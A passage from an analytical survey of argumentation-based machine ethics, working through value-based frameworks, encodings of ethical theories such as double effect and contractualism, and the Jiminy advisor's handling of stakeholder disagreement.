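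Katie Atkinson and Bench-Capon later put such arguments into a model in which actions move the world from one state to another, and a function records whether each move promotes or demotes each value. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) uses a similar model, in which an agent ranks safety above good conditions and good conditions above privacy.

In *Towards a Formalisation of Value-based Actions and Consequentialist Ethics*, Wyner, Zurek and Stachura-Zurek (2024) raise two objections to the Atkinson and Bench-Capon model. The model attaches values to changes between whole states, so it is unclear which fact in the new state promotes the value. It also has no simple way to represent having enough of a good. For example, one beer may promote happiness, but eight cause a hangover. An extended version of the model can represent "enough", but they find it very complex.

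### The smart home, worked through

Liao and colleagues let an argument carry several values, namely all the values of the norms it uses:

| Argument | Conclusion | Values |
|---|---|---|
| A (parents) | Do not alert the police | health, responsibility, autonomy |
| B (law) | Alert the police | health, legality |
| C (manufacturer) | Do not alert the police | good to consumers, privacy |
| D (teenager) | If the smoking is medical, nobody may infer that it is illegal | none |
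| E (observation) | The smoking is recreational | none |

They also use the values later than Bench-Capon does. He removes failed attacks before computing extensions. They ignore values at first, compute the preferred extensions {B, E} and {A, C, E}, and then compare the values that each extension contains:

- {B, E}: legality, health
- {A, C, E}: responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, health

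The example ranks the values, from highest to lowest, as legality, responsibility, privacy, autonomy, good to consumers, and health. To compare sets of values, the paper uses two rules from Modgil and Prakken. Under the *democratic* rule, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if, for every value in V₂, V₁ has one that ranks at least as high. Under the *elitist* rule, V₁ is at least as good as V₂ if V₂ has some value that no value in V₁ ranks below. The names are confusing here because, when the ranking is complete, as it is in this example, the democratic rule compares the highest value in each set and the elitist rule compares the lowest.

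The democratic rule selects {B, E} because legality ranks higher than every value in the other set, so the house calls the police. The elitist rule gives a tie because health is the lowest value in both sets.

That tie depends on health being in the law's set, and it is there only because norm n7, which classifies a minor's smoking as illegal, has both health and legality as its values. If the lawmaker had labelled n7 with legality alone, legality would be the law's lowest value, and the elitist rule would select the police as well. If instead the parents had left health off their norm that smoking marijuana is bad behaviour, their side's lowest value would be "good to consumers", which ranks above health, so the elitist rule would exclude the police. Under this rule, a stakeholder can weaken its case by naming one more good that a norm protects.

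The democratic result depends only on which value ranks highest. Of the 720 possible rankings of the six values, the 120 with legality first lead to calling the police, the 120 with health first lead to a tie, and the other 480 lead to not calling the police. Under the elitist rule, 480 rankings lead to calling the police, 120 to not calling them, and 120 to a tie. The parents and manufacturer have five values between them and the law has two, so their side is more likely to hold the highest value and also more likely to hold the lowest. The number of values on each side has no obvious moral relevance.

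The outcome also depends on when values are applied. Suppose the house applied the elitist rule to one attack at a time, as Bench-Capon does with rankings. The manufacturer's lowest value, good to consumers, ranks above the law's lowest value, health, so C would defeat B, B's attack on C would fail, and the only preferred extension would be {A, C, E}. Liao and colleagues instead compare whole extensions. This pools C's values with the parents' values, which include health, so C loses its advantage.

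Finally, the graph leaves out some intermediate steps. In ASPIC+, each step towards a conclusion is itself an argument, including the law's step that the smoking is illegal. The parents and manufacturer object only to calling the police, not to that step, so it would belong to both extensions. Both would then contain legality as well as health, and under the given ranking the democratic rule would give a tie too. The example's result therefore depends partly on how coarsely the arguments are divided.

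### Can a fact attack a norm?

As printed, Liao and colleagues' definition of the attack relation does not fit their example. They divide arguments into *practical* ones, which reason from norms and have values, and *epistemic* ones, which concern the state of the world and have no values. The definition lets practical arguments attack either kind, but epistemic arguments may attack only each other. In the example, D is epistemic and B is practical, so D should not be able to attack B, but their explanation of the decision lists D among B's attackers.

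The last pair in the definition is probably reversed. This makes no difference in the worked case, where the observation E defeats D anyway. It would matter if the smoking really were medical and there were no E. In that case, if D can attack B, the only preferred extension is {A, C, D}, and the house does not call the police. Under the printed definition, D attacks nothing, {B, D} is a second extension, and the democratic rule has the house call the police on a teenager who is taking medicine.

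The printed definition would also let a norm attack an observation, which Bench-Capon rules out. A critic could say that Hal endangered Carla's life by using her insulin, and the reply is that he checked and she had plenty. The critic cannot dismiss that fact by ranking life above it. In the earlier paper *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, Bench-Capon treats factual arguments as free of values and able to defeat any argument they attack.

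This makes it important to decide what counts as factual. D is a doubtful case because it is a claim about the law, namely that a legal norm does not apply to medical use. A lawmaker could reasonably reply that the exception protects health and that legality matters more, but classifying D as epistemic rules out that reply.

### Filtering instead of ranking

Zurek and Wyner (2022), in *Towards a Formal Framework for Motivated Argumentation and the Roots of Conflict*, criticize value-based frameworks for leaving unclear how an argument relates to its value. Norm n7 supports their criticism, since nothing in its content determines whether it should be labelled "health". Their alternative uses values earlier, to determine which premises a person will argue from.

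Wallner, Wyner and Zurek (2024), in *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+*, give each agent a *limit*, which is its minimum standard for a value, and a *weight*, which is its rating of a proposition on that value. The agent rejects a proposition if its weight is below the limit for any value, and otherwise accepts it. The agent always accepts a proposition to which it is indifferent. In Wyner and colleagues' coffee example, someone with a low standard for taste drinks both good and bad coffee, while someone with a high standard drinks only good coffee.

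Here are the numbers from an example by Wallner and colleagues, applied to the proposition that the house should alert the police:

| Agent | Legality (weight, limit) | Autonomy (weight, limit) | Accepts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 3, 2 | 2, 1 | yes |
| Parents | 2, 1 | 2, 3 | no |

The law and the parents agree on how well the proposal does on autonomy, but the parents have a higher standard. The parents therefore remove the proposition from their premises, add its negation, and drop every defeasible rule that uses or concludes it. Each agent then builds its own arguments and computes its own grounded extension. The group accepts only the arguments in every agent's extension.

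This gives every stakeholder a veto. Wallner and colleagues prove that if an agent rejects a proposition, its negation is always in that agent's grounded extension, so the group can never accept the proposition. The parents could block the call to the police, but the house would have no agreed answer unless the law also accepted not calling them. Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026), in *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, consider this too cautious for moral decisions. If a self-driving car must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and get scratched, the pedestrian's objection is plainly stronger than the owner's, but the agents' extensions may not share either option. Their framework first filters reasons, then compares the weights of those that remain.

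Agents may agree on a conclusion for different reasons. Suppose one parent wants to keep the matter in the family because the parents can handle it, and the other because a police record would harm the child. If each rejects the other's reason, their extensions share only the conclusion. Wallner and colleagues show that such a shared set never contains a conflict but may not be admissible, because the arguments that defend the conclusion are missing. The house could then act on the shared conclusion without being able to give a reason both parents accept.

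Filtering has an advantage over ranking because a stakeholder only has to say how much privacy or health is good enough, not which matters more. It also handles the example of the eight beers, since it represents an adequate level directly. But Wallner and colleagues treat values as private, and other people cannot infer them from the premises an agent uses. That may be realistic for human debates, but it does not suit an advisor that should explain its decisions. With a ranking, a parent can at least see that legality came first in the house's decision.

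Adding the negation of whatever an agent finds unacceptable is also dangerous, because the negation may be false. Wallner and colleagues point out that one can accept that a proposition is true and still refuse to argue from it, but in their formalism the agent also argues for the opposite. Parents who could not accept that their child smokes would enter "the child does not smoke" as a premise. Agents cannot filter axioms, so the builder of a smart home would have to enter the sensor readings as axioms to protect them.

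### Who sets the ranking?

In 2019, Liao and colleagues suggested three possible sources for the ranking. Certification authorities could set it when they approve a product, the user could set it if the system is not critical, or the stakeholders could argue about it in a further layer of argumentation.

A certifier could rank the values differently for each device, since an autopilot can kill hundreds of people and a smart home generally can't. But if the certifier puts legality first and the smart home uses the democratic rule, any extension that contains legality beats any that does not. Both of the law's norms have legality as a value, so the law wins unless the opposing extension also contains legality. This is close to the fixed priority for the law that Liao and colleagues set out to avoid. A certifier may have good reasons to favour the law, but an explicit rule favouring it would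 be easier to challenge than a ranking of values with the same effect.

If the user sets the ranking, the parents can put autonomy first and win a dispute they are part of. Filtering does not remove this problem. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that agents could change their stated preferences to control which arguments win. They expect that in practice designers would usually assign the weights or infer them from context.

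Each stakeholder could submit a ranking of the values, and *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2019) studies this situation. But combining the rankings by majority vote can produce a cycle. Suppose that, from highest to lowest, the parents' ranking is autonomy, privacy, legality; the manufacturer's is privacy, legality, autonomy; and the law's is legality, autonomy, privacy. Autonomy is then above privacy in two of the three rankings, privacy is above legality in two, and legality is above autonomy in two, so there is no top value.

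Modgil and Bench-Capon, in *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, add a further layer in which arguments can express preferences between other arguments. This lets people argue about the values and their order, and the paper describes how a ranking can emerge from that debate. It also shows how to rewrite the result as an ordinary Dung framework, so the extra layer needs no new theory of acceptance.

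Arguing about how to rank values may still require another ranking. Suppose the law's argument is that legality comes first because everyone depends on predictable rules, and the parents' argument is that autonomy comes first because families know their children best. These arguments attack each other and leave two preferred extensions, as the original arguments did. To choose between them, the house would have to rank predictability against local knowledge, and someone could dispute that ranking too. The regress ends only when one side has an argument the other can't answer or someone decides on a ranking.

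Context can sometimes make a general ranking unnecessary. Boissier, Bonnet and colleagues (2017), in *Models for ethical autonomous agents*, object to designers fixing preferences between values in advance, and they treat "this value is important here" as an argument with conditions. In their example, an agent monitors a patient, who asks it not to tell the physician what it sees. Honesty always matters to the agent, but privacy matters only while the patient is not endangering their own health. If the patient eats sweets, which counts as a danger here, the agent informs the physician and does not promise secrecy. If the patient eats none, both values matter and three extensions remain: promise secrecy and keep the secret, inform the physician without promising anything, or do neither. McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, in *CAVA*, also make value-based decisions depend on context. However,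 somebody still had to write the condition on privacy in the monitoring example, and Boissier and colleagues build in a preference between kinds of argument, such as those from desires and those from norms.

Liao and colleagues dropped the ranking of values from the 2023 Jiminy advisor, which instead ranks the stakeholders as a last resort. No one has to decide whether privacy matters more than autonomy in general. But without value labels, the advisor cannot run Bench-Capon's test to find the recommendations that all stakeholders could accept without agreeing on their priorities.

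## Can the main ethical theories be represented as arguments?

A stakeholder who holds a moral theory may want the machine to apply it, not just a list of norms or a ranking of values. Someone then has to turn the theory into a procedure that takes a description of a situation and returns a judgement or, better, an argument. Researchers have tried this for most of the well-known theories, with mixed results.

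### Three theories and one drone

Bonnemains, Saurel and Tessier (2018), in *Embedded ethics*, wrote procedures for utilitarianism, duty-based ethics and the doctrine of double effect, which specifies when someone may do something good that also causes harm. They tested the procedures on a dilemma they devised. A military drone has orders to destroy a missile launcher that threatens an allied ammunition factory. Before the drone can act, the launcher fires at a supply shed close to civilians. The drone can fly into the missile's path, which saves the civilians but destroys the drone and leaves the factory under threat. Or it can destroy the launcher and let the missile harm the civilians.

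Each procedure needs the designer to supply something besides the facts:

- The utilitarian procedure needs a division of the results into good and bad, and a preference between them. It accepts a decision if both its good results and its bad results are preferable to those of the alternative.
- The duty-based procedure needs a label for each decision: good, neutral or bad. It accepts any decision that is not bad.
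- Double effect needs the same labels, plus a judgement of which harms are proportionate to which benefits. It accepts a decision if the decision is not bad in itself, no harm serves as a means to a benefit, and the harms are proportionate to the benefits.

Bonnemains and colleagues label both decisions good, and they rank anything that concerns people above anything that concerns goods. Without that ranking, the utilitarian procedure returns "undetermined" for both decisions. With it, the three theories disagree:

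| Decision | Utilitarian | Duty-based | Double effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shield the civilians | acceptable | acceptable | unacceptable |
| Destroy the launcher | unacceptable | acceptable | depends on how harms and benefits are matched |

The doctrine of double effect rules out shielding the civilians because the drone's destruction is the means of saving them. Destroying the launcher passes that test because harming the civilians doesn't help destroy the launcher. It is less clear whether the harm is proportionate. Bonnemains and colleagues assume that it is proportionate to saving the factory but not to saving the drone. Saving the factory is therefore enough if each harm needs only one benefit that justifies it, but the decision fails if every benefit must justify some harm, because saving the drone doesn't justify any.

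So this version of double effect may allow the drone to leave civilians to be hurt, but never to sacrifice itself for them. Bonnemains and colleagues ask whether people shouldn't expect a machine to sacrifice itself when a human life is at stake. The verdict depends on the designer listing the loss of the drone as a bad result. If the designer treated it as an expense and left it off the list, no harm would be a means to a benefit, and double effect would permit shielding the civilians.

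The procedures also leave out parts of each theory that its adherents consider central. Double effect is usually about intention, but its procedure assumes the agent never wants anything bad to happen and tests only what causes what. A utilitarian adds up benefits and harms, whereas the utilitarian procedure only ranks them. It doesn't count the civilians in danger or the lives the factory might protect later, and it treats even the slightest harm to a person as worse than any loss of goods.

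The representation leaves out more of duty-based ethics than of the other theories. The procedure returns the label that the designer typed in, so it never applies Kant's test of whether one could will a precept as a universal law. Bench-Capon (2020), in *Ethical Approaches and Autonomous Systems*, accepts this limit for machines in general, arguing that the ethics belongs to the designer and that the agent embodies a "rather thin version" of it. A duty-based agent follows rules, but it doesn't discover them or follow them for the sake of the moral law.

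Double effect raises a further difficulty when a bystander could save five people by pushing a large man off a bridge in front of a runaway trolley. The procedure rejects pushing him, as expected, but it also rejects doing nothing, because it counts the five deaths as harms of that decision disproportionate to the man's survival. An agent that followed it would have no permitted option, although many people accept the doctrine because it explains why the bystander should leave the man alone.

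These procedures return verdicts, not arguments, and they don't specify what to do when the verdicts differ. Bonnemains and colleagues conclude that one theory is not enough and suggest combining several through voting or game theory.

### Looking back from every outcome

*Uncertain Machine Ethical Decisions Using Hypothetical Retrospection* (Kolker, Dennis and colleagues, 2023) combines ethical theories in an argument graph and also deals with uncertainty about outcomes. Hypothetical retrospection, an idea taken from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, means imagining each way a decision could turn out and asking whether one could still defend the decision, given what one knew at the time.

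Suppose someone can either take an apple or toss a coin and win a holiday in Hawaii if it lands heads. If they toss and lose, they get nothing, but they can still defend the choice because they had an even chance of something far better. If they take the apple, they cannot answer the objection that they gave up that chance, so they should toss the coin.

The program turns this into arguments with a fixed template, called an *argument scheme*. For every action and every outcome it might have, the program builds the argument that it was acceptable to perform this action in the initial situation, with this outcome at this probability. An argument for one action attacks an argument for another if the answer to both of these questions is yes:

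- Did the other outcome violate a moral principle that this outcome did not?
- Was the other action more likely to violate that principle?

Under the second question, the agent can defend a decision as a good bet. If the coin-tosser loses, someone may point out that the apple would have been better, but this attack fails because tossing had better prospects.

Both questions leave the moral theory open. For a utilitarian, violating the principle means bringing about less utility, and the second question compares expected utilities. For a duty, the first question is whether the outcome includes a breach, and the second is which action made a breach more likely. The program can apply several theories in turn and put all the resulting attacks in one graph. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) similarly lets users change the ethical framework of a debate's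 adjudicator.

An action is permissible if none of its arguments has an attacker. If every action has at least one attacked argument, the program adds up the probabilities of each action's unattacked outcomes. Kolker and colleagues call this total the action's acceptability, and the program picks the action with the highest acceptability.

Their test case is an automated university library. A student starts revising the night before a test, a month after everyone else, and the library detects that all the other students borrowed the same book. It can recommend the book, which uses the other students' data without their consent, or ignore the pattern. If it recommends the book, there is a 0.6 chance that the student uses it. The student passes with probability 0.7 with the book and 0.3 without it. There is also a 0.05 chance that the other students find out.

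Recommending the book therefore gives the student a 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54 chance of passing, against 0.3 for ignoring it. Kolker and colleagues try five sets of moral considerations, and the expected utilities follow from these probabilities:

| What counts | Expected utility of recommending | Expected utility of ignoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing is worth 1 | 0.54 | 0.30 | recommend |
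| Also, others finding out is worth −1 | 0.49 | 0.30 | recommend |
| Also, others finding out is worth −5 | 0.29 | 0.30 | ignore |
| Others finding out is immeasurably worse than failing | not comparable | not comparable | ignore |
| Passing is worth 1, and misusing data is forbidden | 0.54 | 0.30 | ignore |

The choice changes if the value assigned to others finding out falls below −4.8. Because the second question can only be answered yes or no, a lead of 0.01 is enough to reverse the attacks and make ignoring the book fully acceptable. The result is fragile because nobody can measure students' resentment that precisely.

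In the last row, two theories produce attacks in opposite directions. Recommending the book always misuses data and ignoring it never does, so every argument for ignoring attacks every argument for recommending. Under utilitarianism, the outcomes in which the student passes after a recommendation attack the outcome, with probability 0.7, in which the library ignores the book and the student fails. Recommending has an acceptability of 0 and ignoring has 0.3, so the library does not recommend the book.

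Nobody ranked the duty above utility, but in this example it is effectively absolute. Even if the book raised the chance of passing from 1% to 99%, recommending would still score 0 and ignoring would score 0.01. This is because a certain breach of duty exposes every outcome of an action to attack, while a utilitarian objection affects only the bad outcomes.

Kolker and colleagues use Dung's argument graph but not his extensions. They call the case a moral dilemma because both actions have arguments under attack. Under Dung's rules, the dilemma would disappear. The outcome in which the library ignores the book and the student passes anyway has no attacker, and it attacks every argument for recommending. It would therefore reinstate the outcome in which the student fails, making ignoring fully acceptable. (The published pseudocode also gives ignoring a score of 1, because it drops both attacks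 when two theories support attacks on opposite sides of a pair.) Leaving out reinstatement keeps the failed student's complaint in the score, which seems right for a method meant to account for regret.

Kolker and colleagues warn that combining incompatible theories can produce a "worst of both worlds" answer. They also look only at how each outcome ends, so a machine that harms someone and compensates them later might appear to have done nothing wrong.

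### From single choices to plans

Most machines choose sequences of actions. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) applies the same two questions to whole plans, and lets stakeholders rank the theories or treat them as equal. An attack on a plan fails if that plan is better according to a higher-ranked theory. The score is now *non-acceptability*, roughly the probability of ending in an outcome that is wrong in retrospect according to at least one theory, and the planner picks the plan with the lowest score.

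The example is again Hal, the diabetic who has lost his insulin, and his neighbour Carla. Hal's next delivery is 200 minutes away, and he plans in ten-minute steps. He has a 0.6 chance of dying at each step without insulin. If he takes Carla's insulin, she has a 0.1 chance of dying at each step. He has a 0.2 chance of being arrested if he sets out for her house, and he can leave money to cover what he takes. One theory counts only Hal's welfare and another only Carla's, and some runs add a rule about stealing.

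| Theories and their ranks | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Hal's welfare level with Carla's | steal | 0.109 |
| Carla's welfare first | wait | 0 |
| Hal's welfare first | steal | 0 |
| Hal's welfare, Carla's welfare and a ban on stealing, all level | steal | 0.237 |
| Hal's welfare level with a rule that allows stealing with compensation, Carla's welfare below | steal and leave the larger sum | 0.147 |

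Someone can still have a complaint where the figure is zero. When Hal's welfare comes first, the plan still puts Carla's life at risk, but her theory can no longer attack it. Kolker and colleagues treat the fall from 0.237 to 0.147 as a sign that compensation makes the theft more acceptable. They may be right, but Carla's welfare also drops a rank in the last run, so the two figures do not isolate the effect of compensation.

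The ban on stealing is supposed to be absolute, but Hal still steals. The ban raises the score by 0.128, which equals 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.8, the chance that Hal survives two steps and avoids arrest. If that is where the number comes from, the ban counts only in the histories where he lives long enough to take the insulin, and the danger to his life outweighs it. In the library example, the breach was certain, so the duty prevailed. The planner could make the ban absolute by ranking it first, but Hal would then have to wait at home.

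This reflects an old problem about duties under risk, which Kolker and colleagues take from Hansson. If a duty forbids every action that has any chance of breaking it, it forbids far too much. If it forbids only actions whose chance of breaking it exceeds some threshold, someone has to choose the threshold, and a threshold that rises with an action's benefits starts to look like utilitarianism.

The planner took at most 77 milliseconds on these examples, which have 286 combinations of state and time. But Kolker and colleagues expect running time and memory use to grow exponentially, and recommend the method for small problems that deserve close ethical scrutiny.

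### Contractualism and the secret cigarette

Adding up everyone's welfare can justify a serious harm to one person by small benefits to many. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon's contractualism excludes this. An action is permissible, on his view, if one can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues formalise the theory in ASPIC+, and take three restrictions on reasons from Scanlon:

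- A reason must be *personal*: it must concern the interests of someone whom the action affects, and not an impersonal good.
- It must be *individual*: it must rest on what happens to one person, and not on a total across people.
- It must be *generic*: anyone in the same position could raise it, so it cannot depend on one person's peculiar tastes.

In the framework, each moral reason combines a fact, a value and a person. For example, a secret may be sensitive, which matters for the privacy of its owner. Each argument normally contains one such reason and concludes that the machine should or should not act. The other premises are facts that determine who is entitled to object. Only the owner of a piece of information, for instance, can object to its disclosure on privacy grounds, and only if someone else would receive it.

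The worked example is about a household machine that knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette. The smoker's partner is now talking to it. Should it tell? Each person assigns a weight to the secret under two values, and a reason must have a weight of at least 2 to count:

| Value | Smoker's weight | Partner's weight |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 3 | 1 |
| Autonomy | 2 | 2 |

The partner's privacy reason is too weak to count. The smoker's autonomy reason is strong enough but supports no argument, because the autonomy rule applies only to the person who would receive the information. The two remaining arguments are the smoker's privacy, which counts against disclosure with weight 3, and the partner's autonomy, which counts in favour with weight 2, since the partner could make better-informed choices. The privacy argument has more weight, so the machine does not disclose the secret. If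 the smoker had consented to disclosure, an undercutting argument would disable the privacy objection whatever its weight, and the machine would disclose the secret.

The framework captures Scanlon's ban on adding up different people's reasons. If five relatives each had an autonomy reason of weight 2, the smoker's reason of weight 3 would still defeat all five. Not adding reasons up has an awkward result when weights are equal. If a rescuer could save either one person or five, and everyone gave their own life the same weight, the arguments for the two rescues would defeat each other, and the grounded extension would support neither.

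Comparing weights is only part of what Scanlon means by reasonable rejection. His test applies to principles, but the framework takes principles as inputs, such as the rule that a secret's owner may object, and doesn't test whether someone could reasonably reject them. The framework also evaluates only whether to perform one action at a time. A contractualist would also consider alternatives, such as telling the partner to ask the smoker directly, because an objection to one principle may look unreasonable if the objections to every other principle are worse.

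The weights also fit badly with the requirement that reasons be generic. Each person sets their own weights on the general values, so someone with an unusual horror of disclosure has a stronger objection than anyone else in the same position. A person could also strengthen their objection by lying about their weights. If the partner reported an autonomy weight of 3 instead of 2, neither argument would win, and a weight of 4 would make the machine disclose. The smoker could then respond with 5. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues acknowledge that the link between their ordering of arguments and reasonable rejection is still informal.

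One could solve both problems by weighting positions, so that every owner of such a secret has the same claim. People would gain nothing by exaggerating. But whoever set the weights would be deciding how strong a complaint people in that position can reasonably make, which is the question the theory was meant to answer.

### Principles as assumptions

Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, try to avoid weighing moral considerations against each other. In *assumption-based argumentation*, arguments are built from rules and assumptions, and only the assumptions can be attacked. Every assumption has a contrary, and an argument for the contrary attacks every argument that uses the assumption. Baldi and colleagues treat ethical principles as assumptions and assign weights only to facts.

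In their example, a care robot brings medicine to a patient who refuses it. The patient is in a severe physical condition and has reduced mental capacity. There are two principles, respect for autonomy and beneficence, and the rules work as follows:

- If the patient is at risk and beneficence holds, give the medicine.
- If the patient refuses and autonomy holds, do not give it.
- Giving medicine to a patient who refuses it is contrary to autonomy.
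- Withholding medicine from a patient at risk is contrary to beneficence.

Without weights, the framework has two stable extensions. One contains beneficence and supports giving the medicine, and the other contains autonomy and supports withholding it. If the patient had not refused, a single extension would contain both principles, and the robot would give the medicine without violating either.

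Baldi and colleagues set the risk at 0.7 and the strength of the refusal at 0.9, which become weights of 7 and 9 in the program. An argument is as strong as the weakest fact it uses, so giving the medicine has weight 7 and withholding it has weight 9. Each principle's attack on the other uses both facts and therefore has weight 7. A user can set an *inconsistency budget*, and the program may ignore any attack whose weight is within it. With a budget of 7, a third extension appears that keeps both principles. It supports both actions, so the robot can't act on it, but the budget required shows how much inconsistency someone would have to tolerate to keep both principles. Since withholding outweighs giving by 9 to 7, the program slightly recommends withholding the medicine, and a human operator may overrule it.

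The principles have no weights of their own, but the program still weighs them against each other. It compares the danger of going without the medicine with the firmness of the patient's refusal as if both were on one scale, which amounts to giving the two principles equal importance. The recommendation also depends on the scale used. Elsewhere in the paper, Baldi and colleagues describe a risk-assessment system that rates a patient with the same condition and capacity at 95%. With that figure in place of 0.7, the program would recommend giving the medicine.

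The example also treats mental capacity strangely. Reduced capacity raises the risk, which strengthens the case for giving the medicine, but the weight of the refusal stays at 0.9. In medical ethics, people usually ask about capacity to find out whether a refusal is autonomous. Assumption-based argumentation could easily handle an added rule that makes reduced capacity a reason to doubt the refusal. The formalism is better than the example suggests, but whoever writes the rules has to recognise what each fact is relevant to.

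### Virtue ethics

All the methods so far start from a decision and test whether it is right. Virtue ethics starts from the agent's character, on the view that a good person will find the right action through practical wisdom rather than calculation.

Bench-Capon has made the best attempt to build virtue ethics into an argument-based system. He observes that varieties of virtue ethics share a belief in many kinds of moral reason and some way of considering them together, and he uses value-based practical reasoning to do this. His scenario draws on Aesop's ant and grasshopper and on the parable of the prodigal son. In summer, an agent can work or play. In winter, an agent who played must ask a worker for food, and the worker can share its surplus or feast on it. Aesop's ant refuses to share, while the father in the parable forgives his son. Feasting promotes the worker's pleasure and sharing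 promotes the other agent's life, so a value-based agent can argue for either and choose according to how it ranks the values.

This is enough to make an agent share its food. But the father gives out of mercy, and the ant might say that it refuses out of justice. Boissier and colleagues note that virtues often conflict like this, with opposite actions each promoting a different virtue. A person is supposed to use practical wisdom to judge which virtue the occasion calls for, and an ordering of values that the designer fixed beforehand is a poor substitute.

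*Virtue Ethics for Robots* (2014) raises a more basic objection. It points out that virtue ethicists mostly study an agent's character over time and care less about what to do in a particular situation, so their concepts have little place in approaches built on principles. Bonnemains and colleagues left virtue ethics out of the drone study for a similar reason, because a single generous act does not make someone generous. An argumentation framework computes what follows from the facts and norms of a single situation. A designer could add the machine's past conduct to the facts, for instance that it has kept this family's confidences for a year, but adding that premise would not make the machine more disposed to keep confidences.

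*Philosophy-informed Machine Learning* (2025) instead treats virtue as an initial bias in a system's training that steers learning toward stable, beneficial traits. This seems a more natural way to represent virtue, but a trained disposition is not an argument, so stakeholders cannot inspect or attack it as they can a norm.

### Particularism

Particularists reject the assumption, shared by all these encodings, that a moral reason works the same way from case to case. The pleasure an action gives is usually a point in its favour, but a bully's pleasure in humiliating someone makes the action worse. If the effect of every consideration depends on the rest of the case, no list of principles will be correct.

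Argumentation can accommodate much of this. An undercutter can block a defeasible norm in the bully's case, and another norm can count pleasure in cruelty as a reason against an action. This is the best reply for anyone who wants to represent particular judgements in a graph, and a utility function with one fixed value for pleasure could not do the same.

The particularist will answer that someone has to write each exception after noticing a case that needs it, and that the exceptions have exceptions. For example, a bully's pleasure at losing a fair game to the victim may be a good sign. The graph then records judgements that people have already made by other means, and doesn't help with the next case. Bonnemains and colleagues have a related doubt about programs that learn general rules from examples. They think it may be impossible to find the right rule for dilemmas like the one on the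 bridge.

Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026), in *Bounded Morality*, suggest a different defence of general rules. They also criticise encoding theories as fixed rules, but they regard the theories as efficient strategies for agents with limited time and information. An agent that considers more people or longer periods has fewer resources left to think through their interactions in detail. A simple rule may therefore be the best approximation it can manage, even if the rule is not true in general. A particularist could accept that much. But Kanwal and colleagues measure every strategy by how far it falls short of an ideal agent that maximises a discounted sum of welfare over time. They say they are not arguing for any ethical theory, but this standard is consequentialist in form, and neither a particularist nor a Kantian has a reason to accept it.

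### Theories and their verdicts

Two different theories can agree about a case. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (Icard, Bourgne and colleagues, 2026) shows this with Sartre's story *The Wall*. Pablo is a prisoner in the Spanish Civil War, and his captors want to know where his comrade Ramon is hiding. Pablo believes that Ramon is at his family's house. In the paper's version, Pablo first says that Ramon is in Madrid, which is false and protects Ramon. He then says that Ramon is in the cemetery. He means this as a lie too, but Ramon happens to be there, and the captors kill him.

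The story resembles a dispute from the 1790s. Benjamin Constant held that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it, and Kant replied that the duty to be truthful has no exceptions. Icard and colleagues encode Kant's position as a ban on saying what one does not believe, which rules out both lies. They encode Constant's position in two ways, with Pablo allowed to lie either because a murderer has forfeited the right to the truth or because the truth would have worse consequences. Both versions permit both lies. A theory that judges lies by their actual consequences permits the one about Madrid but condemns the one about the cemetery.

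The two versions of Constant give the same verdicts on these two lies. To separate them, Icard and colleagues change the questioner into a good friend of Pablo's who is not "a murderer by nature" but has a private motive to kill Ramon. They delete the facts that mark the questioner as a murderer and leave every rule unchanged. The version about rights now forbids the lie, because the friend has not forfeited the right to the truth, while the version about consequences still permits it.

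This is a good way to tell whether someone has encoded a theory or only its verdicts. A list of verdicts covers only the cases its author considered, but an encoded theory should also give its adherents' answers, and for their reasons, when the facts change. The duty-based procedure for the drone fails this test because a designer has to label every new decision. The utilitarian questions about the library do better because the program works out a new answer if the chance of passing changes, although people still have to supply the utilities.

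Even a real encoding may misrepresent the theory. Constant might well say that a friend who means to kill Ramon has lost the right to the truth, whatever the friend's nature. If so, Icard and colleagues have encoded a fixed label for the person, when Constant cared about the person's intention. Their Kantian rules also ban enabling a killing, so they forbid Pablo's honest answer as well as his lies, whereas Kant thought that one should not lie even to a murderer.

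A stakeholder can give the machine a list of norms or a theory. A list of norms may not cover the case of the friend with a motive. With a theory, the machine will have an answer, but it may be one that nobody who holds the theory would accept, such as that a drone must not sacrifice itself to save civilians.

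## How does the system handle disagreement among stakeholders?

Whether stakeholders derive their norms from a moral theory or simply write them down, some of those norms will conflict. The Jiminy advisor gives the arguments three chances to settle a conflict before it ranks the stakeholders. Liao and colleagues call these chances levels:

- At the *individual* level, the advisor builds arguments from each stakeholder's norms separately. It works out which arguments each stakeholder can accept, then checks whether the results conflict.
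- At the *combined* level, it puts everyone's arguments into one graph, so that one stakeholder's argument can defeat another's. Each argument still uses only one stakeholder's norms.
- At the *integrated* level, it pools the norms themselves and builds the arguments again. An argument can now start from one stakeholder's norm and continue with another's.

If the conflict survives, a fourth level applies rules about which stakeholder takes priority.

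*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026), a thesis that builds on the Jiminy advisor, argues against the simpler approach of having stakeholders judge the situation separately and then vote. One stakeholder may have a very relevant argument but no way to share it with the others, who might have changed their position after hearing it.

### When a level contains a dilemma

The advisor applies the same test at every level. It looks for two obligations that each belong to at least one of the level's extensions, where one is a contrary of the other. If both concern options the machine is choosing between, the level contains a dilemma. If there is no such pair, the advisor recommends every obligation that belongs to at least one extension.

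Suppose a smart building that manages a hospital detects smoke and can either sound the fire alarm or alert the nurses' station. If every stakeholder's norms require the alarm, there is no dilemma at the individual level and the building sounds the alarm.

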